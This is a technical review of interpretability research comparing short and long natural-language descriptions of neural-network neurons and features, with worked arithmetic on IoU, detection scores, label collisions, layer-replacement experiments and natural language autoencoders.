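Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels. "Water" applies to 200 pixels, and the neuron is active on 40 of them. "Bus" applies to 60 other pixels, and the neuron is active on 12 of them. Of the water pixels, 55 are blue, and the neuron is active on only 5 of those.

| Formula | Hits | False alarms | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 40 | 160 | 40/260 = 0.154 |
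| water AND NOT blue | 35 | 110 | 35/210 = 0.167 |
| water OR bus | 52 | 208 | 52/308 = 0.169 |

La Rosa and Gilpin rearrange the score so that the denominator is always the 100 active pixels plus the false alarms. Removing blue water is a sensible refinement, but adding buses scores slightly higher, even though the neuron is inactive on 80% of bus pixels. A search based only on the score would therefore add buses rather than remove blue water.

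In general, suppose the current formula has h hits and an IoU of h/U. An OR that adds a new hits and b new false alarms changes the IoU to (h + a)/(U + b). The new hits don't enlarge the denominator, because it already includes every active pixel. The IoU therefore rises whenever a/b, the ratio of new hits to new false alarms, is higher than the current IoU. This makes a worse description easier to improve by adding a barely relevant concept. For the average one-concept description, with its IoU of 0.059, one new hit for about every 17 new false alarms is enough.

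The buses may still belong in the description. The neuron might really respond to both water and buses, or the bus pixels and the water might share a visual pattern that the vocabulary can't express. Mu and Andreas found both kinds when they inspected 128 neurons with their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts and that 69% had learned a meaningful combination. But in about a third of the meaningful cases, the words had no obvious connection. One formula, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", belongs to a neuron that detects vertical rails, which the annotations don't include. Someone who saw only the formula would probably conclude that the neuron is polysemantic.

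Some of the rise from 0.059 to 0.099 was also guaranteed. A limit of ten concepts still allows shorter formulas, so raising the limit can't lower the best score. The search also picks each formula by its IoU on the same images used for the reported score, and with 1,105 concepts to try at every step, a few will fit by luck. However, beam search misses some good formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin built a search guaranteed to find the best formula and found that, when concepts overlap, 10% to 40% of the beam-search formulas were not the best available. The true curve for these images is therefore somewhat higher than the published one, although a curve for new images might be lower.

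### When the score rises and the meaning doesn't get clearer

Mu and Andreas repeated the experiment on a language network that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The concepts were common words, parts of speech and the amount of overlap between the sentences. Here the average IoU was still rising past a length of 30.

Mu and Andreas print five-concept formulas for four of these neurons. Three have IoUs between 0.118 and 0.239 and are fairly easy to interpret. One, for instance, is active when words such as "sitting" or "sleeping" appear in the second sentence. The fourth has an IoU of 0.586, and they describe its role as unclear. Its formula is true when the first sentence contains a noun and the second doesn't contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Nearly every sentence contains a noun, so the formula is probably true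 of nearly every pair. A formula that is true of every pair has an IoU equal to the share of pairs on which the neuron is active, so the high score may show little more than that this neuron is active on more than half of the pairs.

Short formulas were also better for finding neurons associated with errors in the language network. The neurons with the highest IoU tended to be active when the network's answers were wrong (the correlation between IoU and accuracy was −0.60 at length three), and this pattern was clearer with short formulas than with long ones. Mu and Andreas suggest that a neuron that a simple rule describes well probably implements a crude shortcut, such as treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. In the scene network, the correlation was positive (0.31 at length ten) and grew with length. The more useful length therefore depends partly on what the researcher is looking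 for.

### Weighted lists of concepts

These formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng measured how much the rest matters by setting each neuron of ResNet-50, a larger image network, to zero and recording how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 10% of its total effect, and the top half for 77%. A formula could therefore match the strongest activations perfectly and still leave out most of the neuron's effect.

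One remedy is to write more formulas for each neuron. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide a neuron's activations into ranges and find a separate formula for each range. Oikarinen and Weng describe the result as five ranges and 15 concepts per neuron, interacting in complicated ways, and consider it hard to understand.

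Their own descriptions are weighted sums:

predicted activation = w₁P(c₁) + w₂P(c₂) + … + wₖP(cₖ) + constant

Each P(c) is the probability that concept c is present in the image, and each w is its weight. For one neuron of ResNet-50, the description is 2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47. A picture that certainly shows a lobster gets a prediction of 2.92, one that certainly shows a flute gets 1.77, and one with neither gets 0.47. CLIP-Dissect, an older method that gives each neuron a single label, labels this one "lobster", which would miss every flute. Weights also express strength, which AND and OR can't. However, a sum can't express that two concepts matter only when they occur together.

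Oikarinen and Weng fit the description in four steps:

1. Estimate the probability of each concept in each image. One version takes the labels that come with the images. The other uses SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and a list of 8,438 concepts.
2. On 70% of the images, fit weights for all the concepts at once. The fit minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero.
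3. Build a short list one concept at a time. Try the ten highest-weighted concepts that are not yet on the list and add the one that predicts best. Stop at ten concepts, or earlier if no addition raises the correlation on another 10% of the images by at least 0.02.
4. Score the description on the remaining 20% of the images, with a different SigLIP model estimating the probabilities.

The final step makes these results more trustworthy than the IoU curve, because a concept that fitted by luck won't help on new images. For the last layer of ResNet-50, the average correlations were:

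| How many concepts | Using image labels | Using SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| The 4 with the highest weights | 0.296 | 0.355 |
| The 5 with the highest weights | 0.314 | 0.377 |
| Chosen for each neuron by step 3 | 0.292 (4.4 on average) | 0.377 (4.7 on average) |

The fifth concept adds about 0.02 to the average correlation. Squaring the average correlations roughly estimates the variance explained. With SigLIP, the first four concepts explain 12.6%, or about 3.1% each, and the fifth adds 1.6%. With image labels, the fifth also adds about half as much as the average of the first four. Letting the length vary between neurons didn't improve the average scores, but it gives complicated neurons longer descriptions than simple ones.

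CLIP-Dissect scores 0.187 on the same neurons, compared with 0.377 for the weighted lists. The extra concepts are not the only possible reason for the difference, because CLIP-Dissect uses only the strongest activations, whereas the weighted lists are fitted to all of them. On the smaller of two vision transformers, another kind of image network, the weighted lists averaged fewer than two concepts and still scored about twice as high as CLIP-Dissect (0.32 and 0.35, compared with 0.17). On the larger one, they averaged about 1.5 concepts and scored more than three times as high. A large part of the improvement must therefore come from better evidence and better fitting.

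Changing the tools lowered the ResNet-50 score more than removing the fifth concept did. Replacing SigLIP with an older model in the first step lowered the score from 0.377 to 0.324, and restricting SigLIP to the 1,000 class names of the image dataset lowered it to 0.338. Using four concepts instead of five lowered it to 0.355.

A list can be short because one concept describes the neuron well or because no available concept describes it at all. In both cases the procedure stops early because no further concept helps enough. Oikarinen and Weng think the vision transformers' lists are short because their neurons tend to fall into one of these two groups. VGG-16, an image network, has the longest lists, averaging 7.6 concepts, and also some of the highest scores, at 0.43.

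### Five descriptions of one feature

In language models, the obvious way to lengthen a feature's label is to write several descriptions of the same feature. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) collect 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a feature's activations and sort them by meaning into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes a short description of each cluster. OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly responding to a single concept, but the topics in its PRISM descriptions include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

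To score a description, Gemini writes ten texts that fit it, and the researchers compare the feature's average activation on these texts with its activation on 1,000 random ones. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a text written to fit the description activates the feature more than a random text does. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for 60 neurons of GPT-2 XL:

| Five descriptions | Best of the five | Mean of the five |
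|---|---|---|
| Written for the neuron | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Written from random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Borrowed from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

OpenAI's single labels score 0.64 for these neurons. The 0.85 that Kopf and colleagues emphasize is the score for the best of five descriptions, which will usually be higher than the score for a single description. Even when the five descriptions are taken from other neurons, the best one scores 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's labels. A fair comparison for the 0.85 would be the best of five labels from OpenAI's explainer.

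The mean of 0.65 is easier to interpret. A typical PRISM description is about as accurate as OpenAI's label, and the reader gets five of them. If the five describe different things the neuron responds to, together they should cover more of its activity than one label does. But the test can't confirm this because it checks only for false alarms, whereas Huang and colleagues also checked for misses.

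For autoencoder features, even the best of five descriptions had no clear advantage over a rival method that gives each feature one description. The best of five scored 0.57 in GPT-2 Small and 0.54 in Gemma 2, while the rival method scored 0.57 and 0.58. This may be partly because the scoring averages a feature's activation over texts of up to 512 tokens, so a feature that is active on only one or two tokens hardly affects the average.

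Descriptions based on stronger activations scored higher, even when the number of descriptions stayed the same. Kopf and colleagues wrote five descriptions of each GPT-2 XL neuron, using texts from different parts of its activation range. The best of the five scored 0.85 with texts from the top quarter and 0.69 with texts from the bottom quarter, which is hardly better than borrowed descriptions. Some of the extra length is redundant. For a neuron that responds to units of time, the method still produces five descriptions, and nearly all of them mention units of time.

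In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) don't fix the number of clusters in advance. They work with transcoders and group a feature's inputs by the earlier features and attention heads that caused the activation. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. Two texts about different subjects can therefore share a cluster if the same components activated the feature. The explainer describes each cluster from the tokens that mattered, with the rest of the text masked, and then merges the results into one description. The merged description has to cover all the clusters, so its score can't benefit from picking the best of several attempts.

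### Descriptions that rule things out

Extra words can also narrow a description. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, argue that automatic labels for autoencoder features tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity. They structure each description into several components and have the explainer improve it by exploring a tree of revisions. They also add near misses to the test. These sentences resemble ones that activate the feature but do not activate it.

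How much a qualifying phrase improves a label's accuracy can depend heavily on near misses, as EleutherAI's "stop" feature illustrates. Suppose a test has 100 active texts, where "stop" follows "don't" or "won't", and 100 random inactive texts, five of which contain "stop". The label "the word stop" is right for 195 of the 200 texts, and "the word stop after don't or won't" is right for all 200, so the extra words raise accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. If every inactive text contains "stop" in some other phrase, such as "bus stop", the short label is right for only 100 texts, and the extra words raise accuracy by 50 points.

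Ma and colleagues report that both the structured format and the tree of revisions improve the descriptions, but neither result isolates the effect of length. A structured format leaves room for several concepts, so it may help partly by allowing more words. Revision would probably improve even a label of fixed length, because the explainer tries more candidates. Separating the effect of length from that of format would require comparing structured and unstructured descriptions with the same number of words, after the same number of revisions.

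A more direct experiment would give one explainer the same texts each time, cap its description at 5, 20 and then 80 words, and score all three versions on the same new texts, including near misses. It would need many features, because scores for single features are unstable. A similar experiment could vary the number of clusters in Kopf and colleagues' method, but they kept it at five and left other numbers to future work.

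### When many features share a label

A label can also be too short to identify its feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often this happens in a public set of 722 autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Experts wrote the labels by hand, using three words on average. The 722 features have 235 different labels, and 82% of the features share a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applies to 101 features.

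McCann measures the loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Picking out one of N features takes log₂N bits, which is 9.50 for 722 features. A label that belongs to n features leaves log₂n bits undecided, so the average label supplies

log₂N − Σ (n/N) log₂n

where the sum runs over the different labels. The result is 6.65 bits, which leaves 2.85 undecided, as if the reader still had to choose among about seven features. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for about a third of the 2.85, because 101/722 × log₂101 = 0.93. The exact figures need some caution, because the sizes McCann gives for the two parts of the dataset, 470 and 277, don't add up to 722 even after the removal of one duplicate.

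Real dictionaries are much larger. Picking out one feature takes 14 bits in a dictionary of 16,384 features and 17 bits in one of 131,072, the largest that Paulo and colleagues studied. McCann's 235 labels could supply at most 7.9 bits (log₂ 235), and only if each label applied to the same number of features. In a dictionary of 131,072, each label would then cover about 560 features.

Fixing this wouldn't take many words. The 1,105 concepts that Mu and Andreas used form about 610,000 pairs, so two concepts per label would be enough to give every feature in the largest dictionary its own name. The experts' notes on the "plural nouns" features already include some of the missing detail, such as "algebra contexts" and "multiple languages". Stating the layer would also separate some features, but not the ten labelled "she", which all come from one place in one network.

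Identifying a feature is different from predicting its activity. A 17-bit serial number can identify any feature but doesn't predict when it is active. Two features in different layers might be active on exactly the same tokens, in which case one label could predict both perfectly without distinguishing them. McCann counts identical labels but doesn't measure how differently the features behave, so the count can't show how much fidelity is lost when features share a label.

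McCann proposes a score that would help answer this. The method pairs a feature with another that is often active on the same texts, and collects texts on which only one of the two is active. A language model reads the first feature's label and estimates how likely that feature is to be active on each text. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. McCann hasn't yet applied the score to any labels, but extra words should raise it only if they distinguish a feature from its neighbours, not if they would be true of them all.

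### Formulas whose complexity is known

In all these experiments, nobody knows how complicated the feature really is, or therefore how long its description ought to be. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, avoid this problem by describing mathematical formulas instead of features. The formulas come from symbolic regression, which searches for an equation to fit a set of data. A formula's complexity is its number of nodes, where each variable, constant and operation is a node. The formula x₁ × x₂ has three nodes, and the largest in the study has 17.

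A small language model, Llama 3 8B, sees the formula and describes it in words. A separate copy of the same model sees only the words and tries to write the formula down again. The description passes if the two formulas differ by no more than 2% of the data's standard deviation on any of 200 test inputs. If it fails, the explainer tries again at the next of five levels of detail:

- Level 0 gives the overall trend.
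- Level 1 gives each term and whether it raises or lowers the result.
- Level 2 adds how strong the terms are relative to each other.
- Level 3 adds curves and interactions between variables.
- Level 4 is a full account of every term.

Of the 250 runs, 84% passed at some level, and 63% of those passed at level 1. The number of nodes had a correlation of 0.28 with the lowest level that passed, so differences in complexity account for only about 8% of the variation in how much detail the description needed.

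The number of nodes is a crude measure of how hard a formula is to put into words. Formulas for a medical dataset had 9 to 13 nodes but were simple weighted sums, and their median level was 1. The formula for another dataset was always the same and had only 7 nodes, but it multiplied two variables, and its median level was 2. The level also varied by chance, and in four of the five datasets it varied more between repeated descriptions of the same formula than between different formulas. The lowest level that passes therefore depends partly on the language models, which could hide a stronger relation between the level and the formula's complexity.

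The levels don't control the amount of information very tightly, either. The instructions for level 1 call only for the direction of each term, but nobody could rebuild a weighted sum to within 2% without knowing the weights. The descriptions that passed at level 1 for the medical dataset must have included numbers that the instructions didn't call for. The model that rebuilds the formula also gets information from outside the description if it makes a second attempt, because it is told how far off the first one was.

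The 40 runs that failed at every level have no lowest passing level, so the correlation excludes them. Nineteen of them come from one dataset, whose formulas were among the largest in the study, at 12 to 17 nodes. If those formulas failed because they needed more detail than level 4 provides, the true correlation between complexity and required detail is stronger than 0.28.

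## Replacing features with their descriptions inside the model

Mayrhuber and colleagues could check a description by having a language model rebuild the formula from it and running the result. Researchers can do something similar with one layer of a language model. They predict every feature in the layer from its description, replace the true activations with these predictions, and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Errors then count only to the extent that they affect the model's predictions. For example, a label isn't penalized for missing faint activations that the rest of the network ignores.

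Bills and colleagues tried replacing features with predictions from their descriptions in GPT-2 XL, but settled for correlation as their measure because of the cost. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) replaced all the features in one layer of Pythia-160M with predictions from one-sentence labels, which did about as much harm as setting the layer's output to zero.

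### One layer of Pythia-160M

The layer they chose is the sixth feed-forward layer, which takes the activation vector x at one token and computes another vector from it. They first trained a transcoder, which is wider than the layer itself, to imitate it:

output ≈ W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + Wₛx + b₂

W₁x + b₁ gives one number for each of 32,768 features. TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. W₂ holds a direction for each feature, so the first term is a sum of 32 directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. The term Wₛx bypasses the features and makes the imitation more accurate.

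The labels have to do the job of W₁ and b₁, which is to determine which features are active and how strongly. The other terms stay as they are. For each test token, the procedure is:

1. Give Llama 3 8B one feature's label and the text up to the token, and ask how strongly the token fits the label, from 0 to 9.
2. Average the ten possible answers by probability, as in simulation scoring.
3. Adjust the average so that the feature is active about as often, and about as strongly, as it really is. This is quantile normalization.
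4. Do the same for all 32,768 features, keep the 32 largest results, and use them in the formula above.
5. Let the rest of Pythia predict the next token.

A single token takes 32,768 prompts, so the 10,000 test tokens took about 328 million predictions.

Paulo and Belrose measured the harm by cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The intact model's loss was 3.19, which corresponds to a typical p of about 4%. Raw increases in loss are hard to interpret, so they also compared the altered model with copies of Pythia saved earlier in training.

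| What supplies layer six's output | Loss similar to a Pythia trained on |
|---|---|
| The original layer | all of the data |
| The transcoder with its true activations | 25% of the data |
| The transcoder with activations predicted from labels | 10–15% of the data |
| Nothing (output set to zero) | about the same, or slightly less |
| Predictions from labels without step 3 | hardly any of the data |

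A simulator that always output 0, regardless of the labels, would have done only slightly worse than Llama did using them. Replacing only some of the features didn't change this much. Compared with using zeros, the loss was slightly lower when the researchers replaced the features that had the best detection scores, and higher when they picked features at random. They got similar results with a sparse autoencoder in place of the transcoder.

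### 32 active features among 32,768

Paulo and Belrose blame false alarms. On any token, 32 features are active and 32,736 are not. A simulator with 99% specificity would wrongly predict that 1% of the inactive features are active, which is about 320 features, ten times the number that really are. They observed a specificity of only around 80%.

| Specificity | False alarms per token | Share of predicted features that are really active |
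|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |

(The last column assumes that the simulator also finds all 32 active features.)

Keeping only the 32 largest predictions limits the number of false alarms that reach the model, but it doesn't ensure that those 32 are correct. If the simulator gave every feature it considered active the same value, 32 picked at random would include about three that were really active at 99% specificity, and about one every six tokens at 80%. Ranking by predicted strength should do better than random picking, but a label has to be very precise for the 32 largest predictions to be the right ones.

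In a detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts, a label with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would let the scorer get 80% of the answers right, which is better than the median label in the tests by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues. But the same label would be nearly useless for picking out the active features on a token.

### How normalization turns false alarms into misses

Llama's raw predictions were far too high, sometimes by orders of magnitude, despite instructions that most tokens should have no relation to the label. Quantile normalization corrects this separately for each feature. It keeps the order of the predictions but replaces the highest prediction with the highest true value, the second highest with the second highest true value, and so on.

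An average feature is active on one token in 1,024, or about ten times in 10,000. Suppose the simulator predicts activity on 2,000 of 10,000 tokens, including nine of the ten where the feature is active. Normalization leaves the ten highest predictions above zero and sets the other 1,990 to zero. If four of the ten highest are correct, the counts are:

| | Active tokens found | Active tokens missed | False alarms |
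|---|---|---|---|
| Before normalization | 9 | 1 | 1,991 |
| After normalization | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Specificity rises from 80% to 99.9%, while sensitivity falls from 90% to 40%. Paulo and Belrose report the same tradeoff, with labels that weren't specific enough without normalization and weren't sensitive enough with it. This kind of adjustment can't improve both, because it doesn't change the order of the predictions. If the simulator ranks a token where the feature is inactive above one where it is active, only a better label or simulator can correct the order.

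The example also shows how partly correct predictions can do worse than zeros. Suppose the feature's activation is 1 whenever it is active. Predicting zero everywhere gives ten errors of size 1, for a total squared error of 10. The normalized predictions give six misses and six false alarms, for a total of 12. If a share q of the top predictions is correct, the error is 2(1 − q) times the error from predicting zero, so the label reduces the error only when q is above one half. Squared error in one feature isn't the same as loss in the whole model, but this may be why replacing randomly chosen features with predictions from their labels did more harm than replacing them with zeros.

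Normalization also uses information that isn't in the label. For each feature, the researchers took the distribution of true activations over 10 million tokens, which shows how often and how strongly the feature is active. Someone with only the label wouldn't know either, so the published result is for the label plus this distribution.

### Whether longer labels would fix it

Paulo and Belrose conclude that labels need more detail, and suggest showing the explainer pairs of very similar features so that it describes how they differ. Their results give this some support, since features whose labels had higher detection scores also had higher sensitivity and specificity in the simulation. But these features may simply be easier to describe, and the researchers didn't try longer labels.

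Some of the false alarms could also come from the simulator. Llama 3 8B is a small model, and Chen's comparison showed that a stronger simulator can make much better predictions from the same labels. A better simulator would probably have made fewer false alarms, but it couldn't have removed all of them without more detailed labels, because it has to make the same prediction for any two features with the same label. If one of McCann's 101 "plural nouns" features is active on a token and the others are not, a simulator that gets the active one right will be wrong about the other 100.

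The loss depended heavily on the number of calibration texts. The true activations came from 10 million tokens, but predictions took so much compute that the researchers had only 10,000 per feature to match to them. For an average feature, the cutoff between zero and non-zero therefore depends on about ten predictions. With 1,000 texts, it depends on one, and the loss was much worse.

When they took the true distribution from the test texts, the result improved enough to beat zeros. They expect that 100,000 calibration texts would do the same, but lacked the resources to check. However, using the test texts gives the method some information about the correct activations. If a feature happens to be inactive on every test text, the normalization sets all its predictions to zero, however bad the label is. The improvement therefore shows that calibration matters, but probably overstates what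 the labels would achieve with more calibration texts.

The transcoder's own errors are a smaller problem for the conclusion. Before any label is involved, they lower the model's performance from that of a fully trained Pythia to that of one trained on 25% of the data. The labels, the simulator and the normalization cause the further drop, to the level of 10–15% of the data. The transcoder's errors still limit the test, because even perfect descriptions of these features couldn't raise the model above the 25% level.

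The obvious next step is to repeat the experiment with the same features and simulator but with paragraphs instead of sentences. No one seems to have published this. Later work on describing features mostly uses scores that take less compute. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to describe a feature from its direction and measures how well the description agrees with a reference label. The paper acknowledges that this agreement doesn't establish that the description is correct. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses both agreement and simulation. Its reference labels score only 43 out of 100 by simulation, so a description that agreed with them perfectly could still predict the feature poorly.

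### Lists of text patterns

An earlier substitution test used descriptions that take much less compute to simulate. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described autoencoder features of GPT-2 Small with lists of token patterns, using an improved version of a method called Neuron to Graph. The method takes up to 16 texts that activate the feature and trims each from the front to find the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then replaces each remaining token in turn with a filler. If the feature stays active, that token becomes a wildcard.

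For a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't", the text "please, whatever happens, don't stop" would shrink to "don't stop". Replacing "don't" with the filler would turn the feature off, so the pattern keeps both words. A text with "won't stop" would add another pattern to the list.

Applying such a list doesn't require a language model, so a computer can check it against every token in a large corpus. The quality of the lists varied widely. For one feature that Gao and colleagues show, 97% of the tokens matching the patterns activated the feature, and the patterns covered 56% of its activations. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%.

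They then predicted all the features at layer 8 from their patterns, turned the predictions back into an activation vector, and ran the rest of GPT-2 Small on it. The loss was lower than they could get by explaining only bigrams (pairs of neighbouring tokens), and it improved as they used autoencoders with more features and fewer active at a time. The patterns therefore preserved some information about the text beyond the last two tokens, although the researchers say the method can capture only very simple patterns.

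The sizes of the predictions may have helped. Gao and colleagues multiplied each feature's predictions s by a constant chosen to fit the true activations a as closely as possible:

constant = average of (s × a) / average of s²

In the earlier example, where four of ten predictions are correct and every activation is 1, the constant is 0.4, so each prediction shrinks from 1 to 0.4. The total squared error falls from 12 to 8.4, below the 10 for predicting zero. This scaling never does worse than predicting zero on the texts used to fit it, because an inaccurate description gets a constant near zero. Quantile normalization leaves false alarms at full size. With this scaling, the labels for Pythia might therefore have done better than predicting zero without being made longer.

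This evidence still doesn't justify ranking patterns above sentences, because the two experiments used different models and different baselines. The baseline matters a great deal. Setting one feed-forward layer to zero leaves the rest of the activation vector intact, so the model still works fairly well. Gao and colleagues replaced the whole vector, and setting that to zero does far more damage. For example, when they put the output of their largest autoencoder, which has 16 million features, into GPT-4 using true activations, it recovered 98.2% of the loss caused by zeros. Yet GPT-4's loss was then no better than that of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

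### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

The best-known successful replacement is older than both and didn't use sentences. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the image network InceptionV1 that activate on curves at particular angles. They worked out how the network computes these neurons, then wrote the weights of a new set by hand. According to Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the work covered hundreds of neurons over five layers, and a small Python program filled in the weights.

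Cammarata and colleagues compared the hand-coded neurons with the original ones on computer-drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of angles and radii. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, reports that the original circuit had about 50,000 parameters and that inserting the hand-coded neurons "(mostly)" recovered the network's performance.

The Python program specifies how each neuron is computed from the ones before it, whereas Paulo and Belrose replaced only the step that determines which features are active and left the rest of the transcoder as numbers. The program is also precise enough that no language model has to interpret it, so errors can't come from a simulator.

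The program can be short because the neurons follow a common rule. Olah (2023) explains in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that earlier curve detectors excite a later one when their orientations match and inhibit it when they are opposite. A neuron that detects a different angle has the same weights, rotated, so once someone has written the rule for one angle, each further neuron takes little more than a new angle. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found curve detectors built from line detectors in a different kind of image network, so the general plan isn't unique to InceptionV1.

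Most features are harder cases than curves, which are unusually easy to study, partly because, as *Curve Detectors* points out, artificial curves are simple to generate. In 2020, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. By 2023, he saw polysemantic neurons, which respond to inputs that share no common rule, as a fundamental obstacle to this kind of work, and said that language models pack features together much more than image networks do.

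Even the curve neurons are only part of how the network represents curves. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1, and *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares the resulting features with the original neurons. The autoencoder features fill most of the gaps between the angles the neurons cover. The newer paper treats both sets as fragments of one continuous quantity, the orientation of the curve. A hand-built copy can therefore match its target neurons and still miss some of what the network computes about curves.

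### What a feature does to the output

The Pythia experiment did not describe any feature's effect on the model. W₂ stayed in place, so a feature that Llama correctly predicted to be active still had its full effect. Perfect labels would therefore have passed the test without explaining W₂'s half of the layer.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) show how much a description can miss when it is based only on the text that activates a feature. One feature they studied is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. When they forced it to a high value, the model wrote about war. Together, but not separately, these observations suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

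A simple way to describe a feature's effect is to multiply its direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. An explainer then describes the 50 tokens whose scores the feature raises most and the 50 whose scores it lowers most. Another method is to increase the feature's activation while the model processes random texts, and record which tokens' scores change.

To test a description, researchers held the feature at a high value while the model continued openings such as "I think". A judge model then read the description and three sets of continuations, one produced by raising this feature and two by raising other features, and picked the set that fitted the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Descriptions based on outputs usually did better on this test than those based on activating texts, but usually did worse when the test was whether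 sentences written to fit the description activated the feature.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B:

| Relation between the descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| The output description is a more general version | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

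They included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so the share of similar pairs is probably lower among features in general.

Combining the sources of evidence gave the best results overall. For Gemma 2, the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points on both tests. Some of that gain may come from length. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that detailed descriptions do well on one test partly because they give the model that writes the test sentences more chances to include a word that activates the feature. They suspect that concise descriptions are easier for the judge in the other test to match. But when a language model condensed the separate descriptions into one coherent text, the result did worse on both tests than the descriptions placed side by side.

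## Paragraph-length descriptions written by trained models

Most of the descriptions so far came from general-purpose language models that looked at examples of a feature's activity. Researchers can also train a model to write descriptions by rewarding it when a second model can reconstruct the original activation vector from the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their system writes several short paragraphs about one activation vector, and vectors rebuilt from the paragraphs explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals. When they compressed the paragraphs to two or three sentences, the rebuilt vectors were much less accurate.

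### From a vector to text and back

A sparse autoencoder compresses an activation vector into a few active features, which someone then has to label. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead compresses the vector into an English description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model under study.

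- The verbalizer turns the vector into text. Its prompt is always the same and contains one placeholder token. The researchers rescale the activation vector and insert it where the placeholder's own numbers would go, and the verbalizer then writes its text one token at a time.
- The reconstructor turns the text back into a vector. It has only the layers up to the one the vector came from. It reads the text inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map converts its numbers at the last token into a guess at the original vector. The map is necessary because a model that has just read a description is in a different state from one that has read the original passage.

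The reconstructor never sees the passage, so anything specific it gets right about the vector has to come from the text. Write h for the true vector, ĥ for the rebuilt one and h̄ for the average of all the true vectors, each true vector having been scaled to length 1. Training minimizes the average squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², and the fraction of variance explained is

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

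If the text would fit any passage equally well, the reconstructor can't do better than guess the average vector, and the FVE is 0.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the squared error as 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the true and rebuilt vectors, so readers can convert an FVE into an angle. If the average vector has a squared length of 0.5, guessing it every time gives an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An FVE of 0.7 then means an error of 0.15 and a cosine of 0.925, while an FVE of 0.35 means a cosine of 0.84. A rebuilt vector can therefore point in roughly the right direction even when its FVE is low.

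Training goes like this:

1. Cut passages off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 write about each one. Train the verbalizer to produce Claude's text from the activation vector at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the vector from the text. This is the warm start.
2. Give the verbalizer new vectors and let it write about them.
3. Let the reconstructor rebuild each vector from the text. The verbalizer's reward is minus the squared error.
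4. Use reinforcement learning to make texts with high rewards more likely. At the same time, train the reconstructor on the same texts to reduce its error. Repeat from step 2.

The warm start is necessary because an untrained verbalizer has never received a middle-layer vector in place of a token, and writes nonsense. Claude was told to name, in at most 150 to 200 words, the four or five most important features that a language model would use to predict the next token, with the last one about the end of the passage. Claude saw only the passage and had to guess what a model would do with it, so the warm start trains the verbalizer to imitate Claude's guesses.

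The reward does not require the text to be true or even readable. The text stays readable because of the warm start and a penalty on the verbalizer for drifting too far. In early runs without the warm start, the text sometimes became gibberish while the FVE kept rising.

The verbalizer's description has to be under 500 tokens. Anthropic trained on vectors from longer passages, so the verbalizer couldn't get a high reward by copying the whole passage, although it sometimes quotes sentences.

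### Reconstruction scores at Anthropic and elsewhere

The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 adds about as much as going from 100 to 200. Longer descriptions may account for some of this gain, but the verbalizer also learned what to write, and the reconstructor improved too.

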